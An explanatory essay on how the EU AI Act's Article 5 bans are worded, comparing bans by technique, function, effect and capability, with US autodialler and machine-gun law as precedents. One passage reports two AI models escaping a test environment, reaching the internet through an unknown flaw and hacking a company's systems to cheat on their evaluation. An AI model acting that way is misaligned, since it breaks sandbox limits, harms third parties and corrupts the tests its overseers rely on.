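# Defining prohibited AI uses by function or by technique as capabilities change

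## How the European Union came to ban certain AI uses

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state, and its fifth article bans a short list of AI uses. Regulators around the world had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as the legal scholar Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, but the EU chose binding rules.

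A law can define a banned AI use by its technique or by its function. A legislator worried about police cameras that recognise passers-by, for example, can ban comparing faces in live video with a database (the technique) or identifying people at a distance by any means (the function). The two wordings may cover the same products when the law passes but different ones a few years later, because engineers have found another way to get the same result or because a single model can now do everything the law lists without having been built for it.

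### What a prohibited practice is

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as minimal, limited, high and unacceptable. A company may sell a high-risk system, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, if it meets a long set of requirements. Article 5 prohibits uses at the unacceptable level unless a written exception applies.

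The Act calls these uses "prohibited AI practices", and its drafters chose the word "practices" deliberately. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, stresses that Article 5 bans particular things people do with AI and leaves the technologies themselves lawful, whereas the chapter on high risk classifies the systems. The Danish digital agency's main guidance on the article, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, likewise says that the bans apply when someone uses an otherwise lawful system for a forbidden practice. For example, Article 5 bans using software to infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons, while elsewhere the Act generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk.

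Most of the bans cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the statute, contains the current definitions. Placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either for first use by whoever will run it or for one's own use. The Act doesn't define "use", but the Commission reads it to cover any point in a system's life after release, and to include misuse.

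Both providers and deployers can breach Article 5. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. Suppose a software company sells a tool that infers employees' moods from webcam video, and a call centre installs it to track morale. The company, as provider, breaches Article 5 by selling the tool for that purpose. The call centre, as deployer, breaches it by running the tool on its staff. Where responsibility is less obvious, the Commission would divide it according to who in the chain is best placed to prevent the harm.

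Much depends on a system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider therefore writes much of the evidence about what its own system is for. Four of the original bans (crime prediction, face scraping, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation) forbid putting a system into service only when this is done "for this specific purpose". The ban on live biometric identification by police is narrower still. It covers only use, so a company does not breach it by selling such a system to a police force.

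The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Open-source systems are not exempt from Article 5. The scope of the research exemption is unclear because the Commission has also interpreted "putting into service" to include in-house development. Future of Privacy Forum thinks this interpretation is hard to reconcile with the exemption and wants the Commission to clarify. The ambiguity matters for any rule about what an AI system does inside the laboratory that built it.

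### The eight original bans

In the order of the article, with its lettering, the eight are:

- (a) Manipulation: subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.
- (b) Exploitation: taking advantage of age, disability or a social or economic situation to distort behaviour, with the same condition of harm.
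- (c) Social scoring: rating people over time on behaviour or personal traits, where the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context.
- (d) Crime prediction: assessing the risk that a person will offend, based solely on profiling or personality traits.
- (e) Face scraping: building or expanding facial recognition databases by untargeted collection of images from the internet or CCTV.
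- (f) Emotion recognition: inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
- (g) Biometric categorisation: using individuals' biometric data, such as face or gait, to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.
- (h) Live biometric identification: police use of real-time remote identification in publicly accessible spaces, except for listed aims such as finding abduction victims.

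The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

With this list the legislators judged the risks themselves, in advance. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter on Article 5, describes this method as top-down. A regulator has to prove only that a town is practising social scoring, not that the scoring is dangerous there. The bans on manipulation and exploitation are different because their definitions include harm. All the bans still require a case-by-case assessment, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells companies in *Prohibited practices*. But much of the argument in any case will be about whether the facts fit the wording of the ban, so the wording matters more than it would in a law that required a court to weigh the risks afresh.

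### Timeline

The list took about five years to write, and the legislators have already added to it.

- **2019:** The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body that the Commission had appointed, publishes ethics guidelines and then policy recommendations.
- **February 2020:** The Commission publishes a White Paper setting out options for regulating AI according to risk.
- **April 2021:** The Commission proposes the AI Act, including a first version of Article 5.
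- **December 2022:** The Council, which represents the national governments, agrees its position.
- **June 2023:** The European Parliament adopts its own position, with a longer list of bans.
- **December 2023:** Negotiators for the institutions reach a political deal.
- **August 2024:** The Act enters into force, after formal adoption that spring.
- **February 2025:** The eight bans start to apply on the 2nd. Two days later the Commission publishes guidelines on how to read them.
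- **August 2025:** National authorities gain the power to enforce the bans.
- **July 2026:** The EU adopts an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's notice, it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and was to enter into force three days later.
- **December 2026:** A ban that the amendment added, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, takes effect on the 2nd, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reported.

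The Commission counts the addition as a ninth prohibited practice. The statute splits it into two lettered points, which makes ten.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), are not binding. The cover describes the document as an annex to a decision approving a draft, and versions in all the EU's official languages followed only in July 2025. The Commission acknowledges that authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and says it may revise the guidelines in light of case law or enforcement. They are still the Commission's first detailed account of what the bans mean, with worked examples, and a company deciding whether to launch a product has little other official guidance.

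### Why general-purpose models strain the list

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Act calls a product built on such a model a general-purpose AI system if the product can itself serve a variety of purposes.

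The Commission drafted its list in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the list works best for systems with a single purpose. A regulator can tell what a scoring tool or an emotion detector is for by reading its instructions for use. A chatbot's stated purpose, however, is to help with almost anything. If a landlord asked, the same chatbot that drafts his letters could also rank his tenants by what they post online or guess from a video call whether one of his employees is angry, even though nobody built or advertised it for either task.

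On paper, the landlord's position is clear, because he is a deployer and the relevant bans cover use. The provider's position is much less clear. In its guidelines, the Commission takes the view that the prohibitions apply to any AI system, whether it has an "intended purpose" or a "general purpose", and that providers should not release systems "reasonably likely" to behave or be used in a prohibited way. The Future of Privacy Forum regards this as an extension of Article 5, which did not mention general-purpose systems, and notes that it covers the systems but not the models underneath them.

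It is uncertain how far the extension goes. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will almost inevitably be put to some prohibited use, so a literal reading of "reasonably likely" would make every such product illegal. A workable reading must also take into account something else, presumably what the provider did to prevent the use. The uncertainty matters most for private misuse, because someone who uses an AI system for purely personal ends has no deployer's duties under the Act, and Article 5 can then reach only the provider.

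### Two kinds of red line

People use "red lines" for both the Article 5 bans and a quite different kind of proposal. The Future of Privacy Forum quotes one common definition, "specific boundaries that AI systems must not cross", and another, non-negotiable prohibitions on "certain AI behaviors or AI uses". The second definition covers both behaviours and uses, a difference that is easy to overlook.

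A ban on a use forbids a person or an organisation from doing something with AI, such as scoring citizens or scraping facial images, however capable or crude the software is. The other kind of red line limits what AI systems may be able to do, whoever runs them and for whatever reason. The main proposals concern autonomous replication, in which an AI system sets up running copies of itself without human help or approval, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same.

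None of the bans in Article 5 describes what two OpenAI models did in July 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models broke out of a secure test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did it to cheat on their own evaluation.

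The Act's separate rules on general-purpose models come closer to limiting capabilities. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documentation from the developers of the most advanced models, run evaluations, request access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover. The rules are meant to make developers manage serious risks, but they set no limit on a model's capabilities, so the EU's red lines in the strict sense are all bans on practices.

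### The enforcement record to December 2026

Article 5 has applied for 22 months, and national authorities have had the power to enforce it for 16. National authorities, the Commission and the EU courts appear to have published no fines, infringement decisions or court rulings under it. Future of Privacy Forum found no enforcement or other regulatory action a year after the bans began to apply. A small national case could easily have gone unnoticed abroad.

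The clearest sign of activity since then comes from Denmark, where the digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in September that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited practices, in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). The inspections covered telemarketing among other sectors. An inspection is not a ruling on what a ban means, however. In October, the Act faced its "first enforcement test", according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The test arose from incidents at AI laboratories, which suggests that it concerns the rules on models more than Article 5.

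The way governments have divided enforcement may be part of the explanation. The work belongs mainly to national market surveillance authorities, and several countries have split the list of bans among more than one. In France, the data protection authority, the CNIL, handles points (d) to (h), while the audiovisual regulator and the consumer protection directorate handle manipulation and exploitation. Denmark gives points (a), (b), (c), (e) and (f) to its digital agency and points (d) and (g) to its data protection authority, and the courts' administration also has a role. Ireland's bill, as published in February 2026, would divide the bans among the central bank, the workplace relations body, the media regulator and the data protection commission. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this division to lead authorities to interpret the same words differently, and without a ruling from the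 Court of Justice, nothing would reconcile their interpretations.

Data protection authorities had already acted against some of the same practices under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In some of those cases they allowed facial recognition, or treated the faults in an emotion recognition system as fixable. These cases offer some indirect help in understanding Article 5, but the GDPR is a different law with its own tests of lawfulness. The evidence on the wording of Article 5 itself is mostly about interpretation, and comes from the statute, its drafting history, the Commission's guidelines, and the arguments of lawyers, regulators and campaigners over what each phrase covers.

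## Four ways to word a ban: technique, function, effect and capability

Technique and function are two of four ways in which a legislator can describe a forbidden AI use:

- A technique-based definition names the means, such as a method, a type of data or a design feature.
- A function-based definition names what the system does, or what someone uses it for, whatever the means.
- An effect-based condition limits the ban to cases where a stated harm or result occurs or is likely.
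- A capability threshold names what a system is able to do, whether or not it has ever done it.

Function and capability are easy to confuse. A law against wounding people still allows kitchen knives, but a law against anything that can wound would ban them all. Function also differs from effect. Software that identifies everyone at a rally has performed its function once it produces the list, even if nobody on the list is ever harmed as a result.

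The legal scholar Jonas Schuett covers three of the four in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), which he revised after the Commission proposed the AI Act. He sorts the sources of AI risk into technical approaches ("how it is made"), applications ("what it is used for") and capabilities ("what it can do"). He has no separate category for effects, which legislators often attach as a condition to one of the others.

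Real bans mix the four kinds of wording. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes the AI Act as sorting technologies "by what they do", which fits the ban on social scoring well enough. But the ban on face scraping prohibits a way of collecting data, and the ban on manipulation combines several kinds of technique with a condition of significant harm.

### One ban, four wordings

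Suppose a parliament wants to stop anyone from covertly identifying people in a crowd, at a demonstration for instance. Its drafters could write any of these:

- By technique: nobody may film people in a public place without their knowledge and compare their faces with a database of stored faces.
- By function: nobody may use an AI system to find out who the people in a public crowd are without their knowledge.
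- By effect: nobody may use an AI system on a public crowd in a way that causes someone in it significant harm through the loss of their anonymity, or is reasonably likely to.
- By capability: nobody may supply an AI system that can correctly name half of a test group of strangers from ordinary street video.

There are several ways to identify a stranger. Face matching software turns each face in a video into a list of numbers and looks for the closest entry in a database. Gait recognition does the same with the way people walk, so wearing a mask doesn't prevent it. A cell-site simulator imitates a phone mast, which lets its operator identify nearby phones. According to Texas Policy Research's *When Surveillance Outpaces the Constitution*, the Texas Department of Public Safety recently bought four SUVs, for about $4.5 million, reportedly equipped with these simulators.

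The fourth way needs only a general-purpose chatbot with web search. A user uploads a photograph of the march. The model picks out a hand-painted jacket and finds a public post from that morning in which a woman shows off the same jacket and says where she is going. It then returns her name.

| | Technique | Function | Effect | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face matching | Covered | Covered | Only if significant harm is likely | Covered, if it comes with a database |
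| Gait recognition | Missed | Covered | Only if significant harm is likely | Covered, if accurate enough and with a database |
| Phone signals | Missed | Doubtful: may involve no AI system | Doubtful for the same reason | Missed: needs no video |
| General-purpose model | Missed | User covered, provider doubtful | Only if significant harm is likely | Depends on the test, even if nobody uses it this way |
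| An innocent case it catches | A tourist's phone that sorts holiday pictures by face, passers-by included | Rescuers who use AI to name unconscious casualties after a stadium crush | A reporter who names an officer filmed beating a demonstrator, and costs him his job | A general assistant that scores well and that people use for homework |

The technique wording does not cover three of the four systems. The drafters could replace "faces" with "biometric data" to bring in gait, then add device signals, then clothing. If they kept broadening the wording until it included "any data whatever", they would end up with the function-based ban.

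The function wording does best, but it has weak points. A camera network can follow a man in a red coat all day and record whom he meets without recording his name, so it may not have been used to find out who he is. A cell-site simulator identifies a handset, which its owner may have lent to a friend. The company behind the chatbot sells it for general assistance and has not used it on any crowd. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes this last problem in the Commission's first draft, under which a vendor could try to avoid a ban on selling manipulative systems by selling a general-purpose one and letting the buyer configure it.

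A functional definition can also end up specifying a technique. Under the European Commission's *Recital 17*, part of the Act's preamble, remote biometric identification "should be defined functionally", whatever the technology, but the same sentence requires a comparison of biometric data with a reference database. The search for the painted jacket uses neither biometric data nor a reference database.

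Under the effect wording, a police force could quietly keep for ten years a register of everyone who attended a march, and no authority could act until it showed that harm was likely. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius similarly criticize the harm condition in the draft ban on manipulation, because harm that builds up without any single event being serious enough to count is hard to prove. The reason to include a harm condition is that it keeps trivial uses out of the ban.

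The capability wording applies earliest, before anyone points a camera at a crowd. But the ability to name strangers depends on a combination of parts. A face matcher cannot name anyone without a database, so a supplier could sell the matcher alone and leave the customer to add the database. The threshold also permits a system that names 40 strangers out of 100, which at the same rate would name 40,000 people at a march of 100,000. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse to name strangers, and the wording does not specify whether that chatbot still "can" name them.

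### The case for naming the function

Governments often say that law should regulate conduct or outcomes rather than particular technologies, a principle called technology neutrality. In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) found that people use the term in several divergent senses, and asked whether neutrality achieves what legislators want from it. As an argument for function-based bans, technology neutrality rests on three premises.

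One argument against defining a ban by technique is that harm depends on what someone does to a person, not on how they do it. A demonstrator whose employer learns that she marched is equally exposed whether her face or her phone identified her. Schuett quotes two American scholars, Casey and Lemley, who make a similar point that the law needs rules about unsafe driving but doesn't need to decide whether a car counts as a robot.

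But how a function is performed often changes the harm. Facial recognition is harder to avoid than phone tracking, because people can leave a phone at home. Biometric Update's *Defining remote biometric identification technically and legally* quotes a blog post which points out that a system looking for one person in a crowd has to scan everyone in it. A police officer who happens to recognise someone at a march performs the same function as the software, and hardly anyone would ban that. People object to identification that is cheap, continuous and applied to everyone, and those are properties of the technique. The function wording also refers to technique, because it includes the phrase "use an AI system".

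Another premise is that techniques change faster than statutes. The United States wrote its main law on the privacy of electronic communications in 1986. Cooper (2026) argues in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* that forty years of technical change have opened gaps in that law that only technology-neutral rules will close.

This premise is true, but functional wording ages too. Birnhack's *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* argues that a law that names no technology still rests on its drafters' assumptions about technology, and that new technology exposes those assumptions. The phrase "identify people in a crowd" brings to mind a camera and a watchlist, and its drafters probably never considered a chatbot reading social media.

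The legal scholar Paul Ohm went further and argued against technology-neutral surveillance laws. He reasoned that when a statute names its technologies, legislators have to reconsider it as technology changes. That is an advantage where legislators act promptly, but a ban that names techniques leaves a new technique lawful until they amend it.

Courts can fill some of the gap. Leenes, a professor of technology regulation at Tilburg University, describes in an editorial how the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the purpose of a provision protecting property to hold that it covered electricity. A company facing a fine would argue that it could not have foreseen such a reading.

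The last premise, that functional words stay clear as technology changes, is the weakest. The red coat and the borrowed phone already show "find out who people are" becoming less clear. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, a 2015 journal article, explains that a company told to achieve a certain result may have to guess which technology will achieve it, whereas a company told to install a certain component knows what to do. Small firms find this hardest. Some regulators respond by listing examples of technologies that satisfy the standard, which brings techniques into the guidance even though the law leaves them out.

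### The case for naming the technique

The best argument for naming techniques is that people must be able to know in advance what the law forbids. This is a legal principle in the EU, and Schuett cites a Court of Justice judgment that EU rules must let people "know precisely the extent of the obligations" imposed on them. American courts can strike down a statute so vague that ordinary people have to guess at its meaning.

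Legal theorists discuss the same problem as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 90 km/h is a rule, so drivers know what is legal before setting off. If the law instead requires a reasonable speed, which is a standard, a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Louis Kaplow, an American scholar of law and economics, argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write because someone must decide in advance what is allowed, while standards take more work to follow and apply because people must decide this again in each case. Rules are therefore better suited to frequent, uniform conduct, and standards to rare, varied conduct. Covert identification is hard to place in this scheme because it would be frequent if the law allowed it, which favours a rule, but its form keeps changing, which favours a standard.

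However, a technique-based ban is not always a rule, and a function-based ban is not always a standard. A ban on "purposefully manipulative techniques" names a technique but is vague, while a ban on "identifying anyone in a public place by any means" is broad but fairly sharp. Canada's federal privacy law for companies contains a standard that works as a ban. It allows organisations to use personal information only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call this a flexible red line, and the Canadian regulator describes the provision as establishing "no-go zones".

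Certainty also has a drawback, because it helps evaders as much as honest companies. If the law forbids comparing faces, an engineer knows that another method, most obviously gait recognition, can legally do the same job. Vaguer functional wording deters such workarounds because nobody can be sure they are legal.

Supporters of technique-based bans add that an inspector can check for a technique before harm occurs. An inspector who finds a database of face templates and the code that searches it need not wait for a demonstration or rely on the vendor's description, which may be misleading. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that vendors already disguise what some digital products are for, selling stalking software as child trackers. Schuett also thinks that information about the technical approach is easy to obtain.

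This was truer of the products of 2021 than it is of general-purpose models. An inspector who opens a chatbot finds one neural network that both drafts letters and identifies the woman in the painted jacket. Its structure doesn't show which of these tasks people use it for. The inspector therefore has to test the model's behaviour, which in practice means applying a capability threshold.

Another argument is that some techniques have few legitimate uses, so little is lost by banning them outright. Face scraping is the Act's nearest example. The argument is persuasive for such techniques, but there are few of them. Schuett observed that any definition of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, would also include programs that play games. Face matching also has ordinary uses, such as unlocking phones. Even if a technique has few good uses when parliament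 bans it, engineers may find some later.

### Combining the wordings

Neither case is decisive. In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, Koops (2006) treats the choice as a trade-off, because legislation should be abstract enough to last and concrete enough to provide legal certainty. The balance depends on factors such as the goal of the law, how turbulent the technology is and how urgently people need certainty. He suggests putting abstract and concrete rules at different levels of legislation and reviewing them periodically. In the crowd example, a statute could ban covert identification by any means, and a schedule that a minister can amend could list face matching, gait recognition and phone interception as methods the ban definitely covers.

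Schuett also recommends a combination, but of a different kind. He tests technical approaches, applications and capabilities against six requirements for a legal definition: it should not include too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. By his own admission, the scoring is subjective. All three do well on precision, understandability and practicability, and all three leave out cases that need regulating. Only applications avoid including too much, and only capabilities get a clear yes for flexibility. He therefore proposes definitions with several elements, such as a regulation of "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". (In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that people have labelled.)

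Adding elements to the definition makes sense for a regulation that imposes paperwork, because each one spares some harmless systems. In a ban, each element also lets a supplier avoid the ban by selling a system that lacks it. The sample text would not cover a police supplier that trained its face matcher on unlabelled images, or one that sold gait recognition. In Schuett's example the ban covers only systems that use the listed techniques, whereas Koops's arrangement lists techniques only as examples of what is banned.

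Schuett's view that many capabilities could be defined in a binary way has also become less convincing. He reasoned that a system either can physically manipulate its surroundings or it can't. That works for robot arms, but a general-purpose model's capabilities vary with the tools attached to it, the wording of the request and the effort of whoever is testing it.

### A first test: what counts as an "AI system"

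The EU has already replaced a list of techniques with a more functional description in the AI Act's definition of "AI system", which determines whether the Act applies. The bans in Article 5 cover practices involving an "AI system", so they don't apply to anything outside that definition.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software that was developed with one or more of the techniques listed in an annex and could generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives set by people. The annex, titled *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three entries: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". Since nearly all useful software generates outputs for some objective, the annex almost alone determined which software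 counted as AI, and Schuett called the term AI an "empty shell" in this definition.

Critics mostly complained that the list included too much. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) concluded that it covered any software using machine learning or logic-based procedures. In comments that the Council collected in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Ireland's government worried that the list might cover ordinary automated processes. Barczentewicz (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, warned of significant costs for many kinds of software.

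Others feared that a list would miss new techniques. The Commission's answer was that the list could be amended, which Wörsdörfer (2023), in *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes as a way to keep the definition technology-neutral and future-proof. A European Parliament research briefing, Madiega's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), also called the proposed definition technology-neutral, even though the definition depended on an annex of techniques. This use of "technology-neutral" illustrates Reed's complaint that the term is elastic.

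The Council narrowed the definition in December 2022. It dropped the annex, including the general category of statistics. Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) reported that, to count as AI, a system would now need "elements of autonomy" and have to use machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The aim was to separate AI from simpler software, according to the European Commission's notice on the agreed text, *Council of EU*.

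The definition in Article 3 of the final text names no technique. It describes an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. The European Commission's *Recital 12* page, which reproduces part of the preamble, gives the reasons for this wording as legal certainty, agreement with international organisations, and flexibility as technology develops. The recital also names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that enable inference, so the Council's list remains in the preamble.

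The result may not really be functional. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, argue that inference is a structural test, because it depends on how far data, rather than people, shaped the way a system turns inputs into outputs. Their main example is credit scoring. One scorecard deducts 29 points from an applicant who has been 30 to 59 days late with payments at least twice. Although the deduction is the same however the number was chosen, the scorecard is a human-made rule outside the Act if a bank employee chose it, but may fall within the Act if software derived it from old loans.

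Poretschkin and Naeven grade systems by how much data shapes them. At level 0, people fix everything. At level 1, people choose the formula and the data determine its numbers, as in logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of an event such as a loan default. At level 2, the data select among ready-made formulas. At level 3, the data build the structure itself, as in decision trees, and at level 4 they also determine which features of the input the system works with, as in large language models. Levels 3 and 4 fit the Act's definition well and level 0 does not fit it at all, but Poretschkin and Naeven find that level 1 could fall inside or outside it, depending on the reading. This ambiguity matters because the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk and banks often use logistic regression for it.

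The European Commission tried to settle such questions in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are separate from its guidelines on the prohibited practices. They divide the definition into seven elements and then discuss techniques for several pages, from supervised learning to expert systems. The exclusions use other criteria. One exempts systems that help with mathematical optimisation, with linear and logistic regression as examples. A sign that a system belongs there is that people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". Another exempts systems that perform no better than a basic statistical rule, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

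Some of the Commission's examples contradict each other. It counts search methods as AI but excludes a chess program that uses minimax, a search method. It gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but a few pages later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems".

Readers disagree about what the passage on regression excludes. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a study of public registers of government algorithms, takes it to mean that linear and logistic regression are not AI. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, takes it to exclude regression only when it is used to aid optimisation, so a regression model that decides who qualifies for welfare benefits would still be covered. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) also points out a conflict with the recital, under which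 the capacity to infer takes a system beyond basic data processing. The Commission describes some systems as able to infer but still basic data processing.

Linklaters' *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, a law firm's briefing, calls long use "hardly a principled basis" for deciding what counts as an AI system. It is an especially poor basis for a ban, because if a regulator applied it generally, face matching would eventually fall outside the Act once it had been in use long enough. These criticisms date from February 2025, and the Commission kept the disputed passages when it issued the final version that July. In that version, the Commission also concedes that "no automatic determination" of what counts as an AI system is possible.

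The vagueness matters little for large neural networks, which qualify as AI on any of these readings. It matters more for simple software that can still do serious damage. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* reports a warning from the researcher Soizic Pénicaud and the Spanish group IA Ciudadana that fixed-rule systems for scoring people or deciding their eligibility for benefits could fall outside the definition. The cell-site simulator is probably in the same position. Once it has picked up a phone's number, the police can find the owner with one search of a subscriber database, and the Commission gives database searches as an example of software that is not AI. A demonstrator identified this way would have to look for protection in some other law, however well the EU had worded its ban.

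## How bans by mechanism and by purpose have lasted in other fields

Legislators had to choose between banning a mechanism and banning a purpose long before AI, and some of their bans are old enough to show how well each kind lasts. Two American laws, on automatic dialling and on machine guns, define what they cover by mechanism. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines it by purpose, and drug laws have tried chemical structure, similarity to banned drugs, and effect. Disputes that reach a supreme court come from the edges of a law, so these cases are useful for seeing how definitions fail but probably overstate how often.

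### Automatic dialling

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls to mobile phones, emergency lines and hospital rooms from an "automatic telephone dialing system". Congress defined such a system as equipment that can store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and dial them. Telemarketers used such equipment in 1991, and it caused particular problems. Random dialling could reach the emergency services, and sequential dialling could tie up every line of a business with consecutive numbers.

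Companies then built databases of customers and no longer had to guess at numbers. Shanor, in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, calls the number generator obsolescent and says predictive dialling, which calls or texts people chosen from those databases, replaced it.

Noah Duguid's lawsuit tested whether the old definition covered newer machines. In 2014 Facebook sent him several texts warning that someone had tried to log in to his account, although he had never had one. (A previous owner of his number may have signed up for the warnings.) Facebook's system stored numbers and texted them automatically, but did not generate them. Federal appeals courts had split three to three on whether the definition covered systems that merely store and dial numbers. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Facebook.

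Justice Sotomayor, writing for the Court, split the definition into a function, what the equipment must do, and a technique, "how it must do it". Duguid argued that the technique was "senescent" and that the Court should instead ask whether a device could dial without human intervention. Sotomayor replied that every device needs some human intervention, and she declined to decide how much automation is too much. She said Congress could write a more adaptable definition if it wanted one.

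She also pointed out that without the number generator, the definition would cover virtually every modern mobile phone, because phones store numbers and dial them. Their owners could then face penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation for ordinary uses such as automatic text replies. This part of the case is the closest to AI. Without the technique, the definition is a capability threshold that a general-purpose device meets even if its owner has never tried to sell anything. A chatbot that can write and run code would meet even the narrow definition, since a random number generator takes only a line or two of code.

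The ruling left little of the ban. According to TCPAWorld's *Not an Autodialer* (2026), suits under the Act are up sharply this year, but suits over autodialers are near an all-time low. In August a federal court in Missouri dismissed a woman's autodialer claim because the company already had her number and so had no need to generate it. She had asked the company for a quote and then, she alleged, received dozens of calls and texts, some after she told it to stop. Her separate claim under the do-not-call rules survived. Most courts have adopted this narrow reading of the ban, though TCPAWorld doubts that the Supreme Court required one so narrow.

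The evidence is weak for the "torrent of robocalls" that Duguid had warned of. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, received about 48% fewer reports of unwanted calls in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2021. But Telecompetitor's *Robocall Volume Shows Little Sign of Decreasing* cites an estimate by the company YouMail of more than 50 billion robocalls a year, nearly 30 billion of them unwanted sales calls and scams. Neither figure isolates the effect of the ruling.

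One reason may be that the same statute separately restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", whatever equipment places them. This wording has lasted much better. In February 2024 the FCC, the communications regulator, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial", so a 1991 law covered voice cloning without an amendment. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains that the ruling applies even when a live agent operates the voice. Since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to follow the regulator's interpretation, but according to TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025), there is no viable argument that an AI voice is not artificial.

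An artificial voice is still a means, so this comparison does not clearly favor defining bans by function over defining them by technique. But Congress described the voice by how it sounds to the person answering the phone, and the autodialer by a component inside the machine.

General terms can also become outdated. *Federal Appeals Court Holds Texts Are Not "Telephone Calls" Under Section 227(c)(5)* (Eichhorn and Desilme, 2026) reports a July ruling on the provision that lets people sue over breaches of the do-not-call rules. The court applied the meaning that "telephone call" ordinarily had in 1991, a voice call, and noted that neighbouring provisions use a broader term that includes messages. In Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, people on the do-not-call register can therefore no longer sue under that provision over marketing texts.

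### Machine guns

American federal law has restricted machine guns since 1934. It defines them as weapons that can fire several rounds automatically "by a single function of the trigger", without manual reloading. Because the definition referred only to the trigger, it covered all the automatic weapons of the time despite their very different internal mechanisms, and it still covers later ones such as the army's M16.

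It ran into difficulty with the bump stock, an accessory that replaces the part of a semi-automatic rifle that rests against the shoulder and lets the rifle slide back and forth. The shooter keeps one finger still and pushes the rifle forward with the other hand, which bumps the trigger into the finger and fires the rifle. The recoil throws the rifle back and resets the trigger, and the forward push fires it again. An ordinary person can fire about 60 rounds a minute from a semi-automatic rifle without a bump stock and 400 to 800 with one. An M16 fires 700 to 950.

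ATF, the federal firearms agency, concluded on more than ten occasions that a rifle with a bump stock was not a machine gun. In October 2017, a gunman using bump stocks killed 58 people and wounded more than 500 at a music festival in Las Vegas. ATF reversed its position the next year, and owners who did not destroy their bump stocks or hand them in within 90 days faced prosecution. Michael Cargill handed in two bump stocks and sued to challenge the new position.

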